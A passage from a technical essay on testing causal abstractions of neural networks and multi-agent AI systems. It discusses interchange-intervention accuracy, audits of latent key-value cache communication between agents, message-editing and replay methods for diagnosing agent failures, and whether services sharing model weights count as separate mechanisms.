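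In a second task, GPT-2 had to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", which it could do from the inside out or by first rewriting the expression as "X or not Y". At a threshold of 100%, single causal models covered at most half the expressions in layer 10, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, every model and combination covered every expression. A tester who chose 80% as the pass mark would have accepted all the models, although they describe different steps of different methods.

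The gain in coverage is partly built into the procedure, which starts with the largest group for any single model and can only add to it. Swaps between inputs in different groups don't count towards the score. The impostor from the equality task fails only on swaps between inputs with an equal first pair and inputs with an unequal one, so it would get full strength and perfect faithfulness if a tester could apply the two-judge description separately to each kind of input.

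### Regions where a description holds

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses these failures between groups as evidence. It builds a graph in which each input is a point and a line joins two inputs if swaps between them match in both directions. If every input in a set is joined to every other, the set is a region where the description holds exactly. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest such region among 1,000 examples, but a single failed swap could break up a region. The 2026 method accepts a region if at least 98% of its pairs match. It uses only inputs that the network answers correctly, and it then trains a classifier to predict which region a new input belongs to.

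The clearest demonstration again uses GPT-2, trained on a logical task whose answer has the form "(A and B) or C", where each condition is true half the time. The researchers deliberately started from a poor hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer, and found a place in layer 7 where that variable had an IIA of about 0.78.

A place that stores only C would score about this much. Write D for "A and B", which is true a quarter of the time. Swapping C alone makes the network output "D(b) or C(s)", where b is the base and s the source, but the hypothesis predicts "D(s) or C(s)". These differ only if C(s) is false and D has different values on the two inputs, so

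$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\times\left(2\times\tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{3}{4}\right)=\tfrac{13}{16}\approx 0.81$$

The method split the inputs into those where D is false and those where D is true, with good matches within each group and poor ones between them. This suggested adding D as a variable. Repeating the procedure on D separated out A, which recovered the whole structure. It also ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", a different computation that always gives the same answer.

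The impostor would show the same pattern. A tester who looked at what separates its two regions would see that the meaning of the second message depends on the first pair, although the second judge is supposed to have no information about that pair.

In larger models, the regions were sometimes easy to interpret. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs matched in both directions. The good region was mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the hypothesis failed in the middle of the list. The IIA was 98% on new inputs that a classifier, using the model's internal features, assigned to the good region.

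Researchers also tried to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts about that city in Llama-3.1-8B. IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. These high scores are weak evidence. Copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another shouldn't change anything, so coordinates with no effect would also score well. The region where D is true has the same weakness, because the answer there is always "true". The paper concludes that the coordinates don't represent language in general. It also acknowledges that the method needs someone to propose a hypothesis first, and that most of the paper's tests involved hypotheses with a single variable.

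### When the inputs hide the wrong cause

Narrowing the inputs until a description fits can also make a false description pass. Suppose a system has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. An internal variable X₃ copies X₁, the output copies X₃, and X₂ has no effect. In the proposed high-level model, Y₁ determines Y₂, which determines the output. The tester correctly matches Y₂ to X₃ but incorrectly matches Y₁ to X₂.

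If the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the test can't detect the mistake. On (0, 0), the model predicts 0 and the system outputs 0. If the tester copies X₃ from a run on (1, 1), both outputs become 1. Every such swap matches, so the IIA is 100%, even though the wrong input is the cause in the model. The input (1, 0) would reveal the mistake, because the model would predict 0 and the system would output 1.

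Even on inputs where the description predicts the output correctly, it wrongly treats X₂ as a cause. X₂ has no effect on the output, even when the input is (1, 1). Adding the condition "valid only if X₁ = X₂" would make the predictions safe, and testers should state such conditions, but X₂ still wouldn't be a cause. Separately, no finite set of tests can guarantee that a description holds for untested inputs, because someone could build a second system that behaves identically on every tested input and adds 1 to its output on all others.

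A better reply is that the successful swaps support only the claim that the pair of inputs determines the output through X₃. As long as the two inputs are always equal, a translation rule that reads X₂ is the same function as one that reads X₁, so the swaps don't support the tester's further claim about X₂. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition of constructive abstraction would catch the mistake if unequal pairs were possible values, because it requires the translation rule to work for every value of the block.

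Composite systems can easily end up in this position. Suppose a company's support system sends each customer message to two services. One looks up the customer's country and the other identifies the language. A routing service then assigns the customer to the Paris or Berlin office. It uses only the country, but all the French messages in the test set come from France and all the German ones from Germany. If an engineer believes that language decides the office, the results of every ordinary test will be consistent with that belief. Swapping the routing decision won't expose the error either, because it happens after the point where the two signals could differ.

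Swapping only the language service's message exposes the engineer's error. If a tester replaces "French" with "German" on a request from France, the engineer predicts Berlin, but the system still chooses Paris. The services' messages are separate, so a tester can make them disagree even if no customer's request ever has. A real request from a French speaker in Berlin would be a useful second check, in case the routing service reacts to the artificial mismatch.

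The same restriction hides whether the two services are separate mechanisms. A description that merges them into a single service reporting "French customer" or "German customer" also passes every ordinary test and every swap that copies both messages together. The merged service has no value to report for a customer with a French address and a German message, so a tester can find out whether the system treats the two services separately only by swapping one message at a time.

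## Swapping messages between AI services

In a composite system, a tester swaps the messages that services send one another. The tester replaces one service's message with the one it sent on a source request, then lets the other services continue. This is harder to do cleanly than a swap inside a neural network. Services write to files, databases and conversation histories, so the message may not be the only difference between two runs. Services also often give different outputs when run twice on the same input.

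Most published experiments that replace messages measure whether the message makes a difference, for example whether accuracy falls without it, which doesn't test a causal abstraction. Such a test needs a high-level model that predicts a particular answer for each swap, because a message can matter without meaning what its sender's role suggests, as in the impostor composite. Of the experiments described here, only one, by Marincat, states such a model and checks its predictions.

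### A chain of services that passes on a number

In *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained chains of four small services to do arithmetic described in words. The first service reads a starting number from 0 to 16, and each of the others reads one operation. The arithmetic wraps around from 16 to 0. Each service passes a packet of two 896-number vectors to the next, and the last packet determines the answer. All four services share the same weights.

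In the high-level model, each packet carries the current value V and nothing else that affects the answer:

$$V_1 = \text{start}, \quad V_2 = f_1(V_1), \quad V_3 = f_2(V_2), \quad V_4 = f_3(V_3)$$

Suppose the problem is to start at 4, double it, add 5 and subtract 3. The values are 4, 8, 13 and 10. If we replace the second packet with one from another problem in which the value at that stage is also 8, the answer should still be 10. If the other problem's value at that stage is 11, the answer should become 11 + 5 − 3 = 13.

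Marincat ran both kinds of swap on six chains in which each service could see only its own part of the problem. Swapping in a packet with the same value preserved the chain's behaviour in 94–100% of cases at every point tested, while swapping in one with a different value moved the answers towards the predicted number. These figures cover only new problems that the chains had solved without a swap. Chains of this kind solved 58–93% of new three-step problems.

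Marincat also trained ten chains with the same architecture in which every service could read the whole problem. Nine largely memorised the training problems and got only 5–11% of new ones right. The tenth got 84% of new three-step problems right and needed its packets to do so, but packets with the same value were not interchangeable between problems. The packets may have carried other details of the problem, or the services may have reacted to a conflict between the packet and the problem text. Either way, the high-level model is false of this chain, even though the chain depends on its packets and sends them between the same services as the other chains do. A tester can learn from the architecture which block to swap, but not what the block represents.

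### Latent messages and the key-value cache

Marincat's packets are latent messages, made of internal numerical states rather than text. When a language model writes text, it selects one word at a time, and the receiver never sees the close alternatives. Latent messages can preserve some information about those alternatives.

Several recent systems send the key-value cache, a language model's stored state for the text it has processed. In every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token (a word or part of a word), a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant, and combines their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. The cache is large, with 36,000 pairs of keys and values for a 1,000-token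 text in a model with 36 layers.

LatentMAS is a system whose agents are copies of one model. It puts each agent's cache in front of the next agent's, layer by layer, so the receiver continues as if it had already read everything the sender had read. The cache also includes the sender's "latent thoughts", internal states that the sender feeds back into itself without turning them into words. The receiver saves the time of reading a text message, but sender and receiver need compatible models, and people can't read what passes between them.

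The LatentMAS paper reports that accuracy is 2.8% higher overall with caches than with text messages, and attributes the gain to the content of the cache. But higher accuracy doesn't establish that the content is responsible, because a receiver might do better with any well-formed cache. Two audits in the summer of 2026 tested the claim by swapping caches between examples.

### An audit with facts that only the sender knows

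In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) built a task the receiver cannot do alone. The sender reads four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver has to say which of four names goes with a given signal word. The names and words are random strings, so the receiver can learn the facts only from the cache.

Cheng and colleagues then replaced the cache in several ways. A mismatched cache comes from another example in the same batch, so it is as well formed as the right one. A zeroed cache is the right size but contains only zeros. A randomised cache contains noise with the same average and spread as the numbers in the real cache. For the invented facts, they also tried a cache from a sender that had read four irrelevant facts. They checked the task by giving the receiver the right facts as text. The table shows the accuracy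 of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on the invented-facts task and on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, which the receiver can read for itself.

| What the receiver gets | Invented facts | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| the right cache | 100% | 75.2% |
| a mismatched cache | 11% | 74.8% |
| a cache with irrelevant facts | 24% | – |
| a zeroed cache | 2% | 60.5% |
| a randomised cache | – | 0% |
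| the facts as text | 100% | – |

With irrelevant facts in the cache, the receiver did about as well as guessing among four options, which would give 25%. With a mismatched cache, it did worse than guessing because its answers followed the wrong cache. About 64% of them were the letter that was correct for the example the cache came from, compared with 21–23% when the cache held irrelevant facts. This is close to an interchange test, since the copied cache shifts answers toward the one for its source example, but Cheng and colleagues did not specify a high-level model that predicts the answer after each swap.

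They repeated the experiment with five models from three families. The right cache beat the one with irrelevant facts by an average of 76 or 77 points for four of the models, and by 61 for the fifth, Mistral-Nemo. The result also held on Qwen3-8B when the sender read the facts in a paragraph instead of a list.

On the medical questions, a mismatched cache lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while a zeroed cache lowered it by 14.7. The receiver needed a normal cache, but which question the cache came from made no detectable difference. A tester who had tried only the zeroed cache could easily have attributed almost 15 points to the sender's reasoning.

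Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that it is negligible, so Cheng and colleagues also ran equivalence tests to check whether the data rule out an effect of 2.8 points or more in either direction. They took this margin from the gain that LatentMAS's developers report. The data ruled out such an effect for three sizes of Qwen3 on school mathematics and on science questions, and for the 8-billion-parameter model on the medical questions. In one of these seven combinations, the smallest model on mathematics, the right cache had a real but small advantage of 1.5 points. The right cache gave Mistral-Nemo no detectable advantage, but the tests could not establish equivalence.

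The audit then used the invented facts to test two other systems. C2C uses a trained converter to pass caches between different models. In its released version, the receiver answered 23% of the questions correctly with either the correct cache or a mismatched one, so there was no sign that the facts had reached it. KVComm sends the cache from only some layers, here 11 of 36. Its receiver scored 32% with the correct cache and 23% with a mismatched one, so some of the content got through. In both systems, the receiver answered almost every question correctly when it got the facts as text.

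### An audit that splits the total effect

A month earlier, Zhang and Emu (2026) had audited the LatentMAS relay in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, using only ordinary benchmark questions. They compared four conditions: no message, the sender's message about the current question, its message about another question of similar length, and a message the receiver generated for itself with the same amount of computation. They used noise and scrambled messages only for diagnosis.

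Their main result comes from splitting the total effect of the message into two parts:

$$\underbrace{U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{none}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\left(U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}\right)}_{\text{any message}} + \underbrace{\left(U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{other}}\right)}_{\text{this question's content}}$$

U is accuracy under each condition. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

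| Model and task | Total | Any message | This question's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

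In the first row, a message about a different question lowers the smaller model's score by 6 points, and the right content restores 5 of them, so the message seems to have almost no effect overall. The confidence intervals for both the drop and the recovery exclude zero.

Useful content also doesn't have to come from a separate service. On school mathematics, the smaller model scored 2 points lower with the sender's message than with one it generated itself, although the difference could be noise. On competition mathematics, the larger model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 20).

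Zhang and Emu used only 40 to 100 questions per combination and could not show that any of these content effects was negligible. Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions and five rounds of random sampling, so their estimates are much more precise. Both audits found that the right content helps the 4-billion-parameter model with school mathematics, by 5.2 points in one and 1.5 in the other. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the smaller audit found a loss of 2.3 points and the larger one found no difference, which suggests that the apparent reversal between the two models was mostly chance.

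### Why a swap may have no effect

The relay added 76 points with invented facts but almost none with exam questions. The receiver was the same model and received the cache in the same way both times, but it could answer the exam questions by itself.

One such setting is enough to make the cache in LatentMAS a parent of the answer. A tester who had used only exam questions would probably have left out the arrow from the cache to the answer.

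A null result can mean that the channel doesn't deliver the content, as seems to be the case with C2C. It can also mean that the content arrives but the receiver doesn't use it, or that the receiver relies on it only when it can't reconstruct it. The difference matters to an engineer who is considering removing the sender. If the writer in our composite can usually guess the plan from the request, swapping plans may have no effect for weeks of test requests. But if the engineer then removed the planner, the system would fail on the first request whose plan depends on information only the planner has, such as a customer's past orders.

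A tester can distinguish a broken channel from a redundant one by withholding the other information the receiver needs to reconstruct the content. If the message then affects the answer, the channel works. Cheng and colleagues in effect did this with their invented facts. The result doesn't show how much the receiver relies on the message in normal use, when it also has other information.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied that situation with text in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One model drafts an answer, and a second model receives the draft together with its own evidence, such as passages or a database schema. In all 25 combinations of five receivers and five benchmarks, the draft was worth less when the receiver had evidence. With evidence, the draft's average value was close to zero.

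If redundancy alone explained this, changing the draft's conclusion shouldn't matter either. Gong and colleagues rewrote drafts to reverse the conclusion while keeping the citations and the step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations they tested, a wrong conclusion lowered the receiver's accuracy and a corrected one raised it. Of 2,667 questions that the receivers could answer alone, the draft caused them to get 297 wrong. The researchers checked 82 such cases by hand or by audit, and in 77 of them the receiver had adopted the draft's particular wrong answer. The average value was near zero because helpful and harmful drafts nearly cancelled out, not because the receivers ignored them.

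A replacement cache about a different mathematics problem is easier to disregard than a replacement message that reaches the wrong conclusion about the same problem. A more demanding test of latent messages would therefore copy the cache from a run that failed on the same problem.

With text, the part of the message that the tester changes also matters. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measures how strongly one model's message pulls another towards the sender's answer. The reasoning without the final answer pulled by 1.31 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. The final answer without the reasoning pulled by 0.59 logits, multiplying the odds by 1.8. A high-level model that reduces a message to its final answer would leave out much of the message's influence.

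### Editing the messages of failed and successful runs

Developers also replace messages to find out why a task failed. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for Magentic-One, a system in which one agent makes plans and instructs others that browse the web or handle files. A language model reads the log of a failed run, divides it into attempts, and guesses which step went wrong in each. It then rewrites the plan or instruction at that step, and the system continues from a saved copy of its state. The researchers tested each edit three times.

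*DoVer* (ICLR 2026) reports that 17.6% of edited runs succeeded on two sets of harder tasks, and 27.5% on a set of easier ones. In a different system, which solves mathematics problems, 49% succeeded. The paper also found that several different edits could each repair the same failed task.

In a chain of services, different repairs can fix the same failed run. Suppose a bad plan leads to irrelevant passages and then to a wrong answer. Correcting the plan repairs the run, but so does supplying the right passages without changing the plan. A successful repair shows that changing a message is sufficient to fix the run, but it doesn't show that the service that sent the message was at fault. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failures in which human annotators had named a single decisive step, and considered the label uncertain in 14. Often in those cases, the agents had made several attempts, each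 with its own mistake, or two agents had contributed to the same mistake.

A failed repair can be just as ambiguous, because a message can have no effect when the receiver is unable to act on it. Between 29% and 67% of the guesses about what went wrong remained inconclusive, depending on the set of tasks, mostly because the agents had not carried out the new instruction. In one case, the planning agent told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the browsing agent had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, edits to the messages solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

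In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did the opposite and corrupted runs that had succeeded. They studied teams of agents that write software, mainly MetaGPT, whose agents pass structured documents to one another. They divided the documents into 12 fields, including the task statement, the data structures and the programming language, and had a language model write a plausible but wrong version of each. They then looked for the smallest sets of fields whose corruption makes the final program fail.

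A single wrong field is sometimes enough to make the program fail. Of the sets that include the task statement, 97.1% contain no other field, compared with only 21.2% of the sets that include the programming language. In the other 78.8% of the programming language sets, the program fails only if at least one other field is also wrong, so a tester who changed one field at a time would miss those cases. Lyu and colleagues attribute them to incompatibilities between fields, but redundancy could produce the same pattern. If the data structures are clearly written in Python, a later agent can ignore a language field set to Java, unless the data structures are also wrong.

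Neither study tests a high-level causal model. Ma and colleagues predict only that an edit will rescue the run. Lyu and colleagues take their causal graph from the workflow, drawing an arrow wherever one agent's output goes to another. They then measure how much each field affects the program's success. Their ranking is useful in practice, since improving the three highest-ranked fields repaired 73.6% of failed runs, compared with 27.8% for three fields chosen at random. But to test the graph, they would have to predict what the program will do after each change and look for influences that the graph leaves out.

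### Comparing with unchanged replays

An experimenter can safely attribute a changed result to an edited message only if the run would have stayed the same without the edit. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) checked whether unedited runs stay the same, using agents that fix bugs in real software. After each agent had worked through a task, Gonuguntla rebuilt the environment as it had been 30% or 70% of the way through, gave the agent its own history, and let it continue. The agents ran at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next token and should in theory repeat itself exactly.

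Qwen3-4B, the smaller of two models, departed from its original actions after 96% of the early restarts and 90% of the late ones. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, did so about half the time. Errors in rebuilding the environment can't explain this, because 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated commands returned the same code as before. Servers process many requests together and often store numbers at low precision, and tiny numerical differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. The two models used different compression formats, so the difference in their rates may have little to do with their size.

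Gonuguntla tested the effect of having a different model take over partway through a run, which changes a mechanism rather than a message. When the larger model took over early from the smaller one, all the runs departed from the original, but so did 96% of unchanged restarts. The difference was clearer in the very next action, which changed in 74% of the takeovers but only 35% of the unchanged restarts.

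Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this comparison into their score for repairs. They restore a failed run of an office-work agent, replace one action, and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action and subtract:

$$\text{effect} = \text{success rate after the edit} - \text{success rate after an unchanged replay}$$

When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the runs succeeded without any correction. Without such a control, we cannot tell how much of DoVer's 18–28% success rate is due to its edits. The systems are too different to subtract the 27.7% from DoVer's rate, and Canale and Soulis cite another dataset in which plain reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures.

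One of their examples also gives controlled evidence that different edits can repair the same run. Correcting an email at step 43 led to success in all five runs, compared with one in five for the original action. Looking up an order at step 34 led to three successes, compared with none for the original action. A third proposal, changing a refund amount at step 42, never succeeded, although the original action succeeded three times out of five.

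Rerunning later steps can even make an irrelevant step look decisive. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats an agent's run as a causal model and measures a step's importance by having the same model choose that step again. All later steps then run again too, a complication the paper recognises. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows the problem with a small example. Steps a₀ and a₁ are coin tosses with values 0 or 1, a₃ copies a₁ with a probability of 90% and otherwise takes the opposite value, and the outcome is

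$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}a_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_3$$

Step a₀ has no influence on y. Suppose that in the recorded run a₁ and a₃ are both 1, so y is 1. If we redraw a₀ and rerun everything after it, a₁ becomes a new coin toss and the average outcome falls to 0.5. Redrawing a₁ also lowers the average to 0.5, so the two steps seem equally important.

Comparing with an unchanged replay corrects this. If we keep a₀ as it was and rerun the later steps, the average is again 0.5, so redrawing a₀ has an effect of zero. If we keep a₁ at 1 and rerun only a₃, the average is 0.95, so redrawing a₁ has an effect of 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45.

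Mahale's own remedy is to reuse the random numbers of the recorded run, which also gives a₀ an effect of exactly zero. However, in one run in ten, those numbers make a₃ the opposite of a₁. Changing a₁ from 1 to 0 then changes a₃ from 0 to 1, and y stays at 0.5 because a₁ affects it by two routes that cancel out. To detect this, the tester has to hold a₃ at its recorded value while changing a₁. Similarly, if swapping a plan doesn't change the answer, the tester can repeat the swap while holding the retrieved passages fixed.

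Replays need to be checked against the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies of each state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved and restored this too, all the copies matched the original. They note that DoVer and other earlier replay methods do not report how often restored runs match the original.

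How much this noise matters depends on which outputs the tester compares. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final grade was the same in every case, even when the steps leading to it differed. None of Gonuguntla's 359 unchanged restarts altered whether the agent solved the task. However, the agents solved at most 3% of tasks, so this outcome had little room to vary.

The natural control for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a swap in which the source and the base are the same request. In a composite of language models, this control delivers a service's own message a second time and shows how often the answer changes anyway. If the answer changes in 10% of cases, an IIA of 88% on the other swaps may be close to the best that any high-level model could achieve. In a deterministic system, the same score would mean that about one swap in eight contradicts the high-level model.

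## Changing the mechanisms themselves: shared weights and collective agents

Swapping a message changes what one service outputs on one run but leaves every service's function unchanged. Modularity also requires that an engineer be able to change one service's function, for example by making its fact-checking stricter, without changing how the other services work. To test this, someone has to change one service's function and observe the others.

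A company that replaces the model behind its product's planner will want to know whether last month's test results for the writer still hold. It can't find out by swapping plans, because the planner and the writer keep the same functions in every swap.

### Giving each function its own variable

A soft intervention in an ordinary causal model replaces one function and by definition leaves the others alone, so the model cannot express that changing one function changes another. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses *mechanised* causal models, which can express this. These models have the familiar object-level variables, such as plans, messages and answers, and add a mechanism variable for each one, whose value is the function that determines the object-level variable. If M is a message, $\tilde{M}$ is the function by which a service produces M. An arrow from $\tilde{M}$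 to $\tilde{N}$ means that changing the function behind M also changes the function behind N.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, so the mouse learns to go right. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it learns to go left. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism that places the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

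Moving the cheese on a single trial, after the mouse has settled into its habit, has no such effect. This is an object-level intervention, like a message swap. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which introduced mechanised models of games, distinguishes interventions made before the players choose their policies, when they can still adapt, from those made afterwards, when they can't.

Many machine learning methods assume no arrows between mechanisms. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism changes no other, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The principle is reasonable for the physical law that relates altitude to temperature, which is the same in every country. Kenton and colleagues point out that it fails for the decision rules of agents such as the mouse. It can also fail in a composite of AI services, even without any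 learning, because several services may run on the same weights.

### Two judges on one set of weights

In the equality composite, two services each judge whether a pair of objects is equal, and a third compares their messages. Suppose both judges are calls to one model with the same instructions. If $J_\theta$ is the function that the model computes with weights θ, the messages are

$$m_1 = J_\theta(x_1, x_2), \qquad m_2 = J_\theta(x_3, x_4)$$

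As long as the model judges every pair correctly, every swap of one or both messages matches and IIA is 1. The same would be true if each judge had its own model. Swaps can't distinguish these arrangements because they never change θ.

Suppose an update to the weights makes the model treat a triangle and a square as equal. It then misjudges two of the nine possible pairs, triangle–square and square–triangle. The update affects both judges, so the final answer is wrong when the model misjudges exactly one pair, which happens on 2 × 7 + 7 × 2 = 28 of the 81 inputs. On another four inputs, the model misjudges both pairs and the errors cancel. If the update had affected only the first judge, the final answer would be wrong whenever that judge misjudged its pair, which is 2 × 9 = 18 inputs.

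Some updates change both judges without affecting the final answer. If the model starts to output "unequal" for equal pairs and "equal" for unequal ones, both messages are always wrong, but they still match exactly when they should.

| Change to the model | Wrong answers if only the first judge changes | Wrong answers if the judges share weights |
|---|---|---|
| treats triangles and squares as equal | 18 of 81 | 28 of 81 |
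| reverses every verdict | 81 of 81 | 0 of 81 |

A tester who edits weights should therefore compare the messages before and after the edit as well as the answers.

If each judge had its own copy of the weights, an engineer could edit one copy without changing the other. However, the copies would still violate the other half of the independence principle, since anyone who knew how one judge worked would know how the other did. This can be useful, because testing one copy also tests the other.

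Giving the two judges separate instructions restores some independence without a second copy of the weights. If the first judge receives instructions p₁ and the second p₂, rewriting p₁ changes only the first judge. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software adds to the shared ones for certain calls, works similarly. But replacing the shared weights can still change both judges. Drexler proposed having one service criticise another's work. This protection is weaker if both run on one model, since an update that gives the first service a blind spot may give the critic the same one.

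### Which edits to admit

Jørgensen and colleagues extend causal abstraction to mechanised models, and their definitions help determine whether the two judges are one mechanism or two. As in constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own block of low-level variables, and the blocks may not overlap. The mechanism variables are grouped to match. The high-level model is a *mechanised abstraction* if editing low-level functions and then translating the outcome to the high level gives the same probabilities as translating the edit and making it in the high-level model. It is a *strong* mechanised abstraction if every setting of the high-level mechanisms also has a low-level counterpart.

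The answer for the judges is a derivation from these definitions, not a published result. Let f₁ and f₂ be the judges' functions, and let E be the set of edits that the tester admits. If a high-level model treats the judges as two mechanisms with no arrow between them, it implies that f₁ can change while f₂ stays the same. For the abstraction to be strong, E must contain an edit that does this. Suppose E contains only changes to the shared weights, and the judges have the same instructions. Then

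$$f_1 = f_2 = J_\theta$$

both before and after every edit in E. Any edit that changes one function changes the other in the same way, so the model with two unconnected mechanisms is not a strong abstraction.

Since blocks may not overlap, the weights can't belong to both judges. A modeller can either merge the two messages into one variable, with a single mechanism that produces both, or keep two variables and connect their mechanisms, so that a change to one is copied to the other. The connected version predicts the effect of every weight update correctly, but it isn't a strong abstraction, because no weight update gives the judges different functions.

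The verdict changes if E includes edits to each judge's instructions, since rewriting p₁ changes only f₁. It also changes if E includes rerouting the first judge's calls to a different model, which engineers can do in almost any composite system. If E includes every edit that software allows, almost any division into services will pass, just as being able to overwrite any activation makes the neuron-by-neuron description modular almost automatically.

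A short list of edits can mislead in the other direction. A tester who only rewrites instructions will find that each judge can change alone and may never notice that they share weights. The list should include the changes the system will actually undergo, including weight updates if a supplier regularly updates the model behind both judges.

The analysis also depends on what counts as a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and their procedure for finding agents gives different answers in each case. The same problem arises with the two judges if the weights are treated as an ordinary variable W that affects both messages. Each judge's function would then be "run the stored weights on this pair", which no update changes, so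 the two functions would look independent. An update would still change both judges, but it would appear in the model as a change to their shared input.

### Cartwright's toaster

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems have to be modular. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) describes a toaster whose rack is bolted to a lever. When the lever moves, it pushes the rack open and breaks the electrical circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but nothing in the working toaster moves the rack without affecting something else. She is arguing against the claim that every effect in a causal system has some cause that affects it and nothing else in the system.

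A defender might say that the bolt is the rack's own cause, since removing it would stop the rack but not the lever. Cartwright replies that the bolt is part of what makes this a toaster of this design, not one of the causes at work inside it. She adds that universal modularity has strange consequences for a device sealed so well that nobody can affect one step inside it without affecting all the others. Defenders of modularity must say either that nobody could build such a device or that its steps don't cause one another.

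Experimenters also manage without being able to change every cause separately. In a drug trial, being treated can itself help patients. Researchers usually give the control group a dummy treatment, so that this effect is about the same in both groups, rather than look for a way to deliver the drug without it.

The best-known defence, by Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, concerns the causal Markov condition, which says roughly that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its own effects tell us any more about it. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they argue that this condition is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate effects, and that nobody can give up one without the other. Replying to Cartwright in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they concede gaps in the argument and reconstruct it. In *Manipulation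 and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they add that violations of the condition would involve spontaneous correlations, which people who think of causes as means of manipulation don't expect. Cartwright, in *From metaphysics to method* (2006), still considers their proof invalid. She also objects that its premise, that any relation that passes a certain test is causal, isn't really about manipulation.

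The example of the two judges supports Cartwright on one point. The swaps show that each message causes the answer, and this remains true even if no available update can change one judge alone. But an engineer who wants to update one judge and still rely on the other's test results needs something closer to the definition in Woodward's *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002). It requires the parts of a mechanism to be modular, meaning that it is possible in principle to change how one part behaves independently of the others.

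The words "in principle" don't specify which changes count. An engineer could copy the weights and give each judge its own file, much as a mechanic could unbolt the rack. Every message and the result of every swap would stay the same, but the engineer could then update one judge alone. Cartwright would presumably say that the engineer had built a different machine.

### Edits behind an interface

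Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, in *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems* (2025), approach the problem from engineering practice. They observe that people who run such systems usually change a rule, such as a policy or a threshold, and seldom fix a value. They develop a logic for reasoning about these changes one part at a time. Each component follows a rule that reads only from a declared list of other components. An engineer can divide the system into two sides that share an interface if three conditions hold:

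1. Components on the left read only from the left side and the interface.
2. Components on the right read only from the right side and the interface.
3. Components in the interface read only from one another.

An edit replaces the rules of specified components and leaves all other rules unchanged. If those components are all on the right, outside the interface, everything already established about the left side at that moment remains true.

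One application is a system in which a language model answers questions using retrieved documents. The retriever, ranker and context assembler are on one side, and the language model and a safety guard are on the other. The model reads only from a port that holds the finished context. No component writes to this port, which satisfies the third condition. The handover is itself an intervention, so a new retriever can't affect the model until someone carries out the next handover. In another example, an engineer changes the guard to block every unsafe draft. This ensures that no unsafe answer gets through at the next step, or at later steps if the guard runs again whenever the draft could have changed.

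This logic is useful for working out what an edit can affect, but it assumes that the edit changes only the rules it names. The interface controls which messages cross the boundary, but it does not control shared weights. If the ranker and the answering model are calls to one language model, an update to that model changes rules on both sides at once. The logic can represent this as an edit with two targets, but only if someone knows to list both, and the guarantee for one-sided edits no longer applies. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they assume fixed interfaces and that their reasoning is only qualitative.

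### Two agents that act as one

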